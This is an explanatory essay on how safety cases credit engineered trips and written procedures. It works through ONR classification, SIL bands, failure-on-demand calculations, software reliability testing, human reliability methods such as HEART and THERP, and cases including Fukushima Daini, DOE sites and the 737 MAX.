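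Bainbridge and the resilience engineers mainly defend skilled judgement, and the carrier research mainly defends organisational discipline. None of them gives much reason to trust written rules alone, yet written rules are most of what ONR ranks lowest. What happened at Daini, for example, is not evidence that staff at a depot will stop filling a tank at the right level.

People can even keep following a rule after its purpose is gone. *Organizing for Reliability* repeats a story about a gun drill that included a step nobody could explain, until a veteran of the First World War recognised it as holding the horses, which were no longer used.

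Still, rules and judgement can work together. If one good operator thinks to test the new water supply before switching to it, a rule requiring that test can make it a habit for the whole site.

### Why famous rescues do not give a success rate

On the tenth anniversary of the tsunami, Nippon.com published *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini* (2021). If the repairs there had failed, investigators would probably have searched the same decisions for mistakes. The operators who shut down the pump at Daiichi Unit 3 also acted under pressure, and their decision was officially recorded as an error.

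This can bias the evidence in either direction. Suppose staff at many plants improvise 200 times. In 150 cases the fix works and nobody writes it down. In 10 it works dramatically and becomes a case study, and in 40 it fails and leads to an investigation. The true success rate is 80%. Someone who read only the case studies would estimate 100%, while someone who also read the investigations would estimate 20%.

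The recoveries of Units 1, 2 and 4 at Daini do not count as three independent successes, because the units shared a superintendent, a surviving power line and a workforce. The timing also helped. The earthquake came on a Friday afternoon, and about 500 people joined the response. Masuda later warned that emergency plans must also work at night and at weekends.

The crews also had working equipment to improvise with. At Daiichi, the tsunami flooded many of the power panels and stopped every emergency generator except one at Unit 6, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report*. Crews connected Unit 5 to the surviving generator and brought both Units 5 and 6 to cold shutdown, with the reactor water below boiling point. But those two reactors were already out of service for inspection and gave off much less heat than the ones that melted down.

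Records of equipment also have gaps. Bainbridge noted that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish it, partly because some types of error may be reported more readily than others.

### Where flexibility belongs among the defences

Supporters of engineered protection can admire what Daini's crews did and still point out that they would have had far less to repair if the sea had stayed out of the pump buildings. One set of cooling pumps at Unit 3 stayed dry, and that reactor reached cold shutdown about 21 hours after the first wave, without replacement motors. Unit 4, on the same site and under the same management, took nearly four days. The Investigation Committee found that TEPCO and the nuclear regulator had not prepared well enough for a tsunami.

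On this view, flexible human action belongs mainly in the later levels of defence and should not be the main protection against a fault that designers can foresee, such as an overfilled tank. Nobody can test an improvised repair in advance, so an assessor has little basis for estimating how often it would fail. After staff have rescued a plant from a fault once, the design should change so that they don't have to do it again.

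This seems right for the petrol tank, but it is harder to apply where people disagree about what designers could have foreseen. The US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO, 2012) concluded from the events at both stations that plants must also prepare for circumstances beyond the design basis. It argued that something unexpected can happen however well people run a plant. No list of faults is complete, and a crew cannot learn to handle a fault that is not on the list after it has started.

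The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Bainbridge wanted automatic protection against very fast failures, and Cook credited designed components with stopping most failures early. Supporters of engineered protection accept that severe accidents may require human judgement. Both sides also have reason to want staff to have time, reliable information and equipment that still works.

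Masuda wanted robust plants as well as resilient crews. He thought it mattered more to carry a spare tyre and have people who could fit it than to try to build a car that never has a flat. After the 2011 accident, in which crews had improvised the repair, TEPCO arranged to keep spare motors and cable on site and to install terminals where power vehicles could connect quickly. It also formed teams that trained once or twice a month in replacing motors, restoring pumps, connecting cables and clearing debris.

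ONR's ranking and Bainbridge's argument still lead to different spending priorities. An operator who follows the ranking will usually look first for better equipment. Bainbridge's argument implies that a depot that automates its filling should also spend more on drills, because its operators will control fewer fills themselves.

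## What an engineered feature must show before it is relied on

Before a depot operator can count on an automatic trip in the safety case, it has to show that the trip is good enough for its job. The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm the trip's failure would cause. In the 2026 draft, ONR sets that amount using the grades of the safety function and the safety measure.

### From the function to the evidence

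The operator first puts each safety function in a category. Category A functions play a principal role in nuclear safety, category B functions make a significant contribution, and category C covers the rest. ONR does not insist on these labels, but it says operators should generally ignore redundancy and diversity in the design when choosing a category. Otherwise an operator could argue that stopping an overfill matters less because the tank has three safeguards, then use the lower category to justify making each one weaker.

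On a petrol tank where an overfill could kill many people, stopping the flow in time would be a category A function. A principal means of doing this, such as the automatic trip, is in class 1. Class 2 covers measures that contribute significantly to a category A function or are a principal means of delivering a category B function. The high-level alarm might be in class 2, and the operator's response would have the same class as the alarm. Class 3 covers any other contributing measure, which here could include the written filling rule.

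Anything the trip depends on is in the same class as the trip. If the trip needs compressed air to close the valve, the air supply is also in class 1, unless the valve closes on its own when the air fails. If the trip shares a signal with an ordinary level gauge, the device that stops a gauge fault from spreading to the trip is also in class 1.

The class then determines which engineering codes apply. ONR expects measures in classes 1 and 2 to follow nuclear, national or international codes, and asks operators to justify any code written for another industry. Class 3 equipment can follow an ordinary industrial code if no nuclear one exists. If there is no suitable code, the operator has to rely on experience, tests or analysis.

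The operator also has to qualify the equipment, which means confirming that it will work in every condition it may face throughout its life. A high-level switch might have to work in petrol vapour, in hard frost and after 15 years in the open. A class 1 switch needs stronger evidence of this than a class 3 switch.

Classification involves judgement, and operators use different schemes, so two sites could put the same trip in different classes. A good reliability figure does not make up for poor engineering. In the 2014 edition of its guidance, ONR sets numerical targets for risk but still calls good practice in engineering and safety management "of prime importance".

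### Designing for failure

A class 1 system should keep working after any single random failure. A tank with two high-level switches but only one shutoff valve does not meet this standard, because the valve could jam. The depot could fit two complete channels, each with its own switch, logic and valve, so that either one alone could stop the flow.

Even two channels may not be enough, because ONR applies the test to every plant arrangement the safety case permits. If technicians are allowed to take one channel out of service while filling continues, a single failure in the other leaves the tank unprotected. The depot would have to fit a third channel, stop filling during maintenance, or show that neither is reasonably practicable.

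Extra channels do not protect against common-cause failures, so ONR also asks for diversity, which means doing the same job in different ways, preferably by measuring different things. One channel could measure the level in the tank and the other the volume the pipeline has delivered since filling began. Designers should also segregate the channels, for example by running their cables along separate routes so that one fire cannot destroy both.

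Where possible, a part should fail in a way that leaves the plant safe. For example, if electric power holds a valve open against a spring, a power cut lets the spring close the valve and stop the flow. This design also causes some unnecessary shutdowns. Where a part cannot fail safely, the operator has to analyse the effects of its unsafe failures.

ONR also wants safety systems to reveal their own faults as soon as they occur. A trip that raises an alarm when its sensor cable breaks gives staff a chance to repair it before the next overfill. A complex design makes this harder, and an operator that cannot avoid complexity has to demonstrate that the system is still reliable.

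Changes to an engineered feature need strict control because test results apply only to the tested design. If a technician moves the feature's trip point or edits a line of its program, the earlier results may no longer hold. This is one reason ONR allows changes only through secured maintenance facilities.

### Safety integrity levels

These design rules do not produce a failure rate. For that, engineers in many industries use IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a band of PFD for systems that rarely have to act. The last two columns of the table come from ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors.

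| Level | PFD band | Failures on demand | ONR class for that band | Best PFD ONR accepts for one computer-based system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 3 | 0.01 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 2 | 0.001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |

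To meet a safety integrity level (SIL), the hardware must have a low enough probability of failure on demand (PFD), and the makers must also use the techniques that the standard lists for that level to prevent systematic faults. A trip with carelessly written software does not reach SIL 3, however reliable its hardware is.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives computer-based systems less credit than the safety integrity level (SIL) bands suggest. It expects a class 1 system to use SIL 4 techniques but accepts a probability of failure on demand (PFD) no lower than 0.0001, the weakest end of the SIL 4 band. For a class 2 system, ONR starts from a PFD of 0.01 and expects a stronger case from the operator for 0.001. Without a robust justification, a computer-based system gets credit only for a PFD of about 0.3, or three failures in ten demands.

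### Calculating the PFD of one channel

For hardware that fails at random, engineers often use a simple approximation:

PFD = (dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval) / 2

A dangerous failure stops the trip from acting when it should. A valve that jams open is dangerous in this sense, but a valve that closes for no reason is not, although it may interrupt a delivery. A failure is undetected if the system does not reveal it before the next test. The test interval is the time between tests that would find such a failure.

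The formula divides by two because a failure can happen at any time between tests. On average, it happens halfway through the interval and leaves the trip out of action for the other half.

Suppose a channel has two dangerous undetected failures per million hours, or about one every 57 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance of a hidden failure in any one year is about 0.0175. The PFD is half of that, about 0.009, which is just inside the SIL 2 band.

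This result assumes that the failure rate is constant, that the product of the rate and the interval is small, that technicians repair faults quickly, and that the yearly test finds every dangerous failure. If the test misses one failure in ten, and nobody overhauls the trip for ten years, the missed failures add 0.009 to the average PFD. The total is then about 0.017, which drops the same hardware to SIL 1.

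### Adding a second channel

If the depot fits a second identical channel and either one can stop the flow, both have to fail before the tank overflows. When the two fail independently and technicians test them on the same day, the PFD is one third of 0.0175 squared, or about 0.0001. This is a third higher than the square of the single-channel figure, because the chance of a hidden failure peaks in both channels at the same time, just before the test.

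Suppose 10% of the failures have a cause that disables every channel at once, such as a batch of badly made switches. Engineers call this share the beta factor. The shared failures behave like failures of a single channel, so they contribute 10% of 0.0088, or 0.00088. The remaining 90% can still coincide by chance, which adds about 0.00008.

| Channels, tested yearly | PFD if all failures are independent | PFD if 10% share a cause |
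|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0088 | 0.0088 |
| Two | 0.0001 | 0.00096 |
| Three | 0.0000013 | 0.00088 |

If a shared cause can disable both channels, adding the second cuts the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) by a factor of about nine, compared with 86 without a shared cause. A third channel cuts it by less than a further tenth. Testing two channels every six months instead would roughly halve their PFD to 0.00046, though each test also gives technicians another chance to leave a switch disabled.

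The result depends heavily on the 10%, which is hard to measure because joint failures are rare. Assuming 2% would give a PFD of about 0.0003, and assuming 20% would give about 0.0018, which is outside the SIL 3 band.

### Why software needs different evidence

Software faults are systematic, so the formula for random failures does not apply to them. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, explain that a program's reliability depends on the chance that a demand involves an input the program handles wrongly. Its failures look random only because nobody knows when the plant will produce such an input.

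Engineers also cannot assume that software that works at two tested values will work at the values between them. A steel beam that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will hold 15, but a program that closes the valve correctly at flows of 10 and 20 litres a second might fail at 15 because of one typing error.

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), written by nuclear regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries, says that testing needs careful justification. It also says that assessors cannot judge software only by testing the finished code, and need evidence about how the developers worked and whether the staff were competent.

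Some of its rules make programs easier to check, though they don't guarantee that a program is correct. For example, developers must not write programs that change their own instructions or allocate new memory while running. They must give every variable a value before using it. They must also retest the software after changing the compiler, the tool that turns their code into machine instructions, unless they can show that the machine instructions are unchanged.

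ONR divides the evidence for software into two parts. The developers have to show what ONR calls production excellence, through recognised standards, quality management and thorough testing. A separate team then examines the finished product, ideally with different methods. If the team finds many faults, ONR does not consider it enough to correct them, because so many faults cast doubt on how the developers worked.

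The independent checks become more thorough as the class rises from 3 to 1. For class 3, a review of the design may be enough. For class 2, checkers may also trace how data and control pass through the program. Class 1 adds formal inspections, checks at the limits of each input, and a study of what happens if an error occurs while the program is running.

### Claiming a number from failure-free tests

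Testing can still support a reliability figure for software. Suppose a trip fails once in 1,000 demands. Its chance of passing any one test is 0.999, so its chance of passing N independent tests in a row is 0.999^N, which falls to 1% at about 4,600 tests.

A trip with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001 or higher would have at most a 1% chance of passing all 4,600 tests. If the trip passes them all, engineers say it has a PFD of 0.001 with 99% confidence. This doesn't mean there is a 99% chance that the PFD is below 0.001, since that chance also depends on what they had reason to believe before the tests.

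For other claims, the number of tests needed for 99% confidence is about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) divided by the PFD. A claim of 0.01 needs about 460 tests, and a claim of 0.0001 needs about 46,000. ONR notes that about 7,000 tests would be enough for the 0.0001 claim at 50% confidence, a level that operators can use for best estimates in a probabilistic analysis.

Few plants could collect this evidence from real events. If petrol reaches the trip level once in ten years, 4,600 demands would take 46,000 years, so testers simulate the demands instead. Bishop and Povyakalo report that the main computer-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station was tested with 5,000 simulated demands to support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001 at 99% confidence.

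The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real demands and occur in the same proportions. If most real overfills begin with a stuck gauge, most of the tests should too. Each test must also be independent of the others, which usually means resetting the system to the same state before each one. Testers also need a test oracle, which is a reliable way to tell whether the system responded correctly. This is fairly easy for a trip, because they can check whether the valve closed.

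If the trip fails even once, the developers correct the software and restart the count, because the earlier passes were recorded on a different program.

### Littlewood and Strigini on the limits of testing

Some systems must be far more reliable than a petrol tank. Designers of critical equipment for airliners work to a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that this limit is not unreasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

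They argued that nobody could show by testing that complex software meets it. If all we know about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, we can give it only even odds of running for another 1,000 without failing. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of running without failure first, or about 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults is not enough, because the gains in reliability shrink as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini examined failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so the remaining faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

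Other evidence can help, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it has limits too. If a development method has produced ten highly reliable systems in ten attempts, and there is no other reason to trust the method, the estimated chance that the next system will be as good is 11 in 12. That leaves far too much doubt to support a claim that the system will fail only once in a billion hours.

A manufacturer could also ask separate teams to write different programs for the same task. Experiments showed that this improves reliability, but much less than it would if the programs failed independently. Some inputs are harder to handle, and different teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

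Bishop and Povyakalo show how much assuming independence can matter. Suppose three different programs vote on whether to act, and each has passed about 4,600 tests. If each had a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001 and failed independently, two would fail together on about three demands in a million. If their faults might overlap completely, the tests support only a joint failure probability of 0.0005 at 99% confidence, which is over 150 times higher.

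Sizewell B's designers avoided relying on two complex programs. The reactor needed protection with a probability of failure on demand of one in ten million, and its two protection systems typically provided one in a thousand and one in ten thousand. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains that the operator could justify multiplying these figures because the second system used simple hardware. ONR considers it an open question whether operators can multiply the figures for two complex computer systems.

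IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held. Faster computers allowed many more simulated tests, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation and the test oracle were correct. They were also surprised that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what reliability could be claimed for a system because it had been developed using the practices for a given SIL.

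But they denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone could claim, and thought it absurd to apply one limit to every system. A protection system with a few lines of code is much easier to examine than an air traffic control network. ONR's limit of 0.0001 for a single computer-based system is therefore best read as a judgement about current techniques, and ONR leaves room to revise it. The argument also does little to weaken modest claims. A depot that needs a PFD of 0.01 can test for it in 460 simulated overfills.

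### Whether the specification was right

A trip can pass all these tests and still fail to protect the tank, because the tests check only whether it meets its specification. Suppose the specification allows two minutes for the valve to close and assumes that petrol arrives at 10,000 litres a minute, so the designer leaves room for 20,000 litres above the switch. The pipeline company later raises the flow to 15,000 litres a minute. The trip responds as before, but 30,000 litres now arrive while the valve is closing, and 10,000 litres spill.

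A second channel with the same trip level would not prevent this spill, nor would separate programming teams working from the same specification. A mathematical proof could show that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification suits the tank.

Statistical testing has the same weakness. Testers choose their simulated demands from the faults already identified, so they never test for a fault that nobody has identified. The trip could pass 46,000 tests at the old flow rate without providing any evidence about the new one.

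ONR tries to catch such mistakes by asking operators to trace each requirement back to the analysis of hazards and faults. Operators also have to look for ways a safety system could misidentify a fault or fail to detect it. These checks help when the specification departs from a correct analysis, but not when the analysis itself left something out.

A precise claim at least makes the assumptions easier to check. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argued that claims of dependability must be explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. If the claim is "the trip prevents overfilling at up to 10,000 litres a minute" rather than just "the trip prevents overfilling", the pipeline company's engineers can see that they need a new calculation before they raise the flow above that rate.

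## What a procedure must show before it is relied on

A filling rule also rests on the claim that somebody will stop the flow before the petrol reaches the top. An assessor can't inspect an operator as they would inspect software, or test the same operator on 4,600 independent overfills. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the task, the conditions in which people do it and how well they have prepared. Analysts can also estimate the probability of human error, but that estimate is much less certain than the one for a trip.

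### From a written rule to a credited action

ONR defines an administrative control broadly, as any operator action that the safety case relies on to keep the plant within its safe envelope. This includes actions that make a fault less likely, limit its consequences or support an engineered safeguard. Locking the test lever on Tank 912 would have counted as one. ONR tells inspectors to look for hidden reliance on such actions, particularly in the maintenance of automatic safety systems.

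Once an operator has justified using a procedure instead of equipment, it has to identify each action the safety case needs and write instructions for it. These must state who does what, when, under what circumstances, how they will know it has worked, and what to do if a limit is broken. "Take care not to overfill the tank" leaves out most of these details. A better instruction would tell the control room operator to close a named valve when the tank reaches a specified level, then confirm that the flow has dropped to zero.

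In design basis analysis, ONR allows credit for an operator's action only if the operator has enough time, enough information to diagnose the fault, and suitable training. An existing plant must also have written procedures and assurance that staff follow them. At Buncefield, the control room staff had enough time to act but lacked the information to diagnose the fault.

Whether staff have enough time can partly be calculated. In an invented example, an alarm sounds when the tank has room for another 200,000 litres and petrol is arriving at 10,000 litres a minute, so staff have 20 minutes to stop the flow. In trials, they take 2 minutes to notice and confirm the alarm, 8 to reach a hand-operated valve and 5 to close it, which leaves 5 minutes to spare. If ice on the path stretches the walk to 12 minutes, only one minute is left, and a wrong turn could use that up. ONR asks operators to consider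 the weather for outdoor tasks, and to allow for conditions during a fault being very different from those on a normal day.

When a safety case relies heavily on a person's action, ONR expects a task analysis. Analysts break the job into steps and work out what the person has to see, know and do at each one, and what could go wrong. The people who do the job should contribute, since they know, for example, which gauge is hard to read at night. Staff should then try the procedure out in a simulator or, if that isn't possible, walk through it on the plant or talk it through step by step.

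ONR suggests writing procedures with one action per sentence, clear warnings, and a clear difference between steps that look alike. Staff might read some procedures step by step every time and consult others only when they need to. If a worker has both hands in a glovebox, a colleague can read out each step.

Emergency procedures need a different style. ONR warns that staff may lose valuable time because they are unwilling to accept that conditions are bad enough to switch to the emergency procedure. It suggests short steps and, for unfamiliar conditions, procedures based on symptoms. With these, an operator can respond to "the tank is still filling" without first working out which instrument has failed.

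Software can now display procedures, gather the readings and carry out some of the steps. ONR still wants the operator to choose the procedure and to be able to interrupt it safely at any point. Staff also need a backup they can switch to within the time the safety case allows.

Finally, procedures must be checked continually, because a change to the plant can make a procedure wrong and a change to a procedure can undermine the safety case. ONR looks for a process that catches both problems, and for periodic audits of whether staff maintain the level of control that the safety case assumes.

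### Specific administrative controls

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Requirements for the Design, Implementation, and Maintenance of Administrative Controls* (2002) gave three examples of what can happen without such checks, all from nuclear weapons sites run for the US Department of Energy. The board advises the department on safety.

At the Savannah River Site, the safety analysis limited combustible material in two rooms to the equivalent of 400 pounds of wood, to protect process tanks from fire. But the procedure for controlling combustibles did not cover that part of the plant. In a review, the contractor found that the rooms might hold as much as 5,670 pounds, about 14 times the limit and enough to feed a fire of 1,200°C and boil off the contents of the tanks. The contractor then limited the concentration of plutonium in the tanks, which would reduce the harm from a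 fire but was another administrative control.

One wing of a building at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee relied on 21 administrative controls against fire. Staff had not always updated them when plans or equipment changed, the contractor often did not follow them, and nobody had a programme for checking that they still worked. The board observed that a fire suppression system could have replaced many of them. At Los Alamos, a new plutonium recovery line depended on procedures to prevent violent chemical reactions, but the laboratory had not planned to include many of these in its formal safety requirements before starting up.

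The board agreed that engineered controls were generally more reliable than procedures, and that procedures were sometimes necessary. It objected that important procedures had not been scrutinized as closely as equipment. It recommended "the same degree of rigor and quality assurance" for both, with design requirements, operating limits, training, periodic checks and a proper analysis of each failure.

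The U.S. Department of Energy responded by creating a category called specific administrative controls. Under the current version of its standard, *Specific Administrative Controls* (2016), assessors put a human action in this category if equipment doing the same job would belong to either of the department's two safety classes. Equipment that the person depends on, such as an indicator, would normally get the same class as the action.

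If the control needs an operator to act, the department requires an evaluation of:

- how clear the instructions are
- how hard the task is
- whether the displays, alarms and other equipment suit the people using them
- how much time there is, including time to recover from a mistake
- stress from noise, heat, protective clothing or time pressure
- hazards in the place where the person has to work

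People who did not design the control should then verify it, for example by watching a dry run. The department also suggests leaving a margin. For example, a store might limit its radioactive material to 90% of what it can safely hold, so that a small counting error does not take it over the amount assumed in its safety analysis.

Managers must investigate violations, and the department warns that identifying "human error" as the cause does little to help them prevent a repeat. If an operator misses a filling limit, a more useful finding might be that two tanks have similar numbers or that the shift was one person short.

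Putting this into practice took a long time. The department told the board in January 2007 that it had finished the promised work. The board kept its recommendation open for several more years and closed it only after further reviews of how sites were applying the controls (ExchangeMonitor, 2014).

### Estimating the chance of human error

An operator could satisfy all these requirements and still not know how often its staff will fail. Human reliability analysis is meant to answer that question. Analysts describe a task, identify the likely errors, judge how the conditions affect them, and estimate a human error probability. When HSE reviewed the available methods, it found 72 potentially relevant tools and acronyms and excluded 37 of them from further investigation.

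One widely used method is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jeremy Williams devised in the 1980s. The analyst first matches the task to one of a few generic types, each with a nominal error probability. Moving a system to a new state by following procedures, with some checking, has a nominal probability of 0.003. The analyst then picks out conditions that make errors more likely. Each has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of the full effect applies:

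Human error probability = nominal probability × [(maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1], with one bracket for each condition

Suppose a depot relies on a second member of staff to check the level in a petrol tank and stop the flow. That person is slightly short of time and fairly new to the job.

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion that applies | Multiplier used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time to detect and correct errors | 11 | 0.2 | (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3 |
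| Inexperience | 3 | 0.3 | (3 − 1) × 0.3 + 1 = 1.6 |

The estimate is 0.003 × 3 × 1.6 = 0.0144, or about one failure in 69 checks. Removing the time pressure would reduce it most, by two-thirds to 0.0048, while replacing the newcomer with an experienced colleague would reduce it by just over a third.

Analysts set the proportions by judgement. One who put the effect of time pressure at 0.5 would get a multiplier of 6 and double the answer. The choice of task type can matter even more. Another analyst might reasonably class the check as a routine, highly practised task that takes little skill, a type with a nominal probability of 0.02. With the original two multipliers, the estimate then rises to 0.096, or nearly one in ten.

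That difference could lead two competent analysts, assessing the same person at the same tank, to disagree about whether the depot should buy a trip. In the earlier cost example, the trip cost £500,000 more than a second person's check and failed one time in a hundred. If the person's failure rate is 0.0144, the trip's extra cost is about 28 times the harm it would prevent, so the depot could keep the rule. If the rate is 0.096, the extra cost is about 1.5 times the harm, and the depot should fit the trip.

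Better data would help, but good data on human error are scarce. Researchers later trying to update HEART went through about 35,000 papers and found only 175 usable sources of data. Most of these supported the original nominal values as starting points, but that doesn't help an analyst choose among them.

### When one check depends on another

A depot might add a second check to make up for an unreliable first one. If two people each miss a high level one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it one time in a hundred. In practice the second person may trust the first, read the same gauge or be just as tired.

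In the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence between the two people. Each level has a formula for the chance that the second person fails once the first has failed. In the table, N is the second person's failure probability when working alone, which here is 0.1.

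| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the second person also fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 0.10 | 1 in 100 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.145 | 1 in 69 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.23 | 1 in 44 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.55 | 1 in 18 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 10 |

When the second check is highly dependent on the first, it reduces the overall failure rate by less than half. Choosing a more careful second person barely helps, because under the formula for high dependence, the probability that the second check fails after the first has failed is never less than 0.5.

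The formulas are conventions, and the analyst still has to judge which level of dependence applies. Two people who read the same stuck gauge have complete dependence for that fault, however conscientious they are. If one reads the gauge and the other calculates the level from how much the pipeline company has delivered, dependence might be low.

ONR considers dependence between human actions an important cause of failure that operators often overlook. It tells them not to claim a very high level of protection by combining supposedly independent administrative controls. The U.S. Department of Energy is more hopeful that procedures can be designed to remove the dependence. For example, staff could take two samples of waste from different places and send them to different laboratories. That seems worth doing, although both laboratories could still make the same mistake if they received the same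 misleading instructions.

A signature on a checklist is poor evidence that a second person checked the work. ONR wants the form to make clear what that person is checking and how, so that they don't treat signing as a formality.

### How well the estimates hold up

Barry Kirwan tested three of these methods in a validation exercise he published in 1997. Ten analysts used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a quicker method from the British nuclear industry. They estimated error probabilities for 30 tasks whose true error rates Kirwan knew. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, and no method clearly did better than the others.

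This is better than guesswork, since the probabilities in such exercises can range over several powers of ten. But a factor of ten in either direction is still a wide margin. For the check on the petrol tank, the range would be from about one failure in 700 to one in seven, and more than a quarter of Kirwan's estimates were wrong by more than a factor of ten.

Researchers from ten countries later tried a different test, described in the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (HRA is human reliability analysis). Licensed crews dealt with simulated accidents in a full-scale replica of a control room at Halden, Norway. Teams of analysts who had not seen the results predicted which actions the crews would find difficult, why, and how likely they were to fail. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (2018) reports that 14 crews and 13 teams of analysts took part. One set of scenarios began with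 a broken tube in a steam generator, and the other with a loss of the water that feeds the steam generators. Each set had a straightforward version and a more complex one.

The estimates varied widely, and for some actions the highest was more than ten times the lowest. The researchers recommended improving both the qualitative analysis, which describes what the crew would see and how they would understand it, and the methods for producing numbers.

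A later American study had fewer crews and nine teams of analysts. Several methods were each used by two teams, so the researchers could compare analysts using the same method. These teams could still disagree, because a method can standardise the arithmetic while leaving analysts to form different views of what the crew would find hard.

Neither study could measure a small error probability directly. If all 14 crews succeed at an action, the true failure rate could still be almost one in five at 95% confidence. The statistical method used at Halden would give an average estimate of about one in 30 from the same result. Showing that the failure rate is no higher than 0.003 would take about 1,000 crews without a failure. The simulator could show whether analysts had correctly identified the hard tasks, but it could provide little evidence about the easy ones, which have the smallest estimated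 error probabilities.

The crews were also handling faults from a control room, at a reactor running at full power, so a depot has to be cautious about applying the results to a worker walking to a valve in the rain.

### The response expected from 737 MAX pilots

Assessors sometimes give credit for a human response without estimating how likely it is. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could lower the nose by moving the stabiliser on the tail. It acted in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when either of two sensors showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. If the pilots corrected the movement with their electric trim switches but the high reading continued, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

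Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing made four assumptions about pilots:

1. They would readily recognise the problem and could counteract it with the normal controls.
2. They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
3. They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
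4. They would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Boeing used them to classify the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That classification then determined the safety requirements for the equipment. An expected human response had therefore lowered the classification before anyone asked how reliable the equipment had to be. ONR tries to prevent a similar problem by telling operators to ignore redundancy when they grade a safety function.

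Boeing tested the failure on pilots in a simulator, but the testers only made the stabiliser move, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause it. On a real flight, the same sensor fault also shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator pilots therefore had a single problem with a fairly clear sign to deal with, instead of the several that crews faced at once in the air.

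False sensor readings triggered MCAS on three flights.

| Flight | How the crew responded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first crash | Switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, then switched it off again and trimmed by hand | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Countered more than 20 automatic movements over six minutes, but not the last few in full | 189 people died |
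| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Appear to have switched off the electric trim with the nose still tending down, then switched it back on | 157 people died |

The three crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. It recommended that manufacturers take account of every alert that might accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method was available for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

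In its warning about dependence, ONR asks operators to look for links between the event that creates a demand and the measure meant to meet it. The 737 MAX had such a link, because the faulty sensor both triggered MCAS and produced the alerts that made it harder for pilots to recognise. Any estimate of pilot error based on the stabiliser movement alone would have missed that link.

The case does not show that pilots are unreliable in general, and three flights are far too few to give a failure rate. The equipment was also at fault because a single bad sensor could activate MCAS. But the assumption about pilots was one reason the safety assessment treated that design as acceptable.

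### Stricter, or only less certain

On paper, supporters of a procedure must explain why equipment could not do the job, a requirement with no equivalent for an automatic trip. The other requirements are much the same. A procedure needs task analysis, drills and retraining, which correspond to a trip's specification, tests and maintenance. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board wanted the same rigour for both.

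In practice, assessors have sometimes held procedures to a lower standard than equipment. A written statement that somebody will act is easy to produce and looks like a finished safeguard. No one at Savannah River would have credited a trip that was not connected to the rooms it was meant to protect. Boeing's assessors could assume that pilots would respond promptly because the guidance allowed it, but they could not have assumed that a new valve would work just because valves usually do.

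A trip and a procedure differ most in how certain their test results are. Testers can reset a trip to the same state before each of the about 460 tests that support a claim of one failure in 100, but staff remember the last drill. If 20 operators each did 23 drills, the depot would have 460 results, but they would not be independent.

Equipment figures are also uncertain. The earlier result for a two-channel trip varied about sixfold depending on the assumption made about shared failures. For human error, an uncertainty of a factor of ten is more typical.

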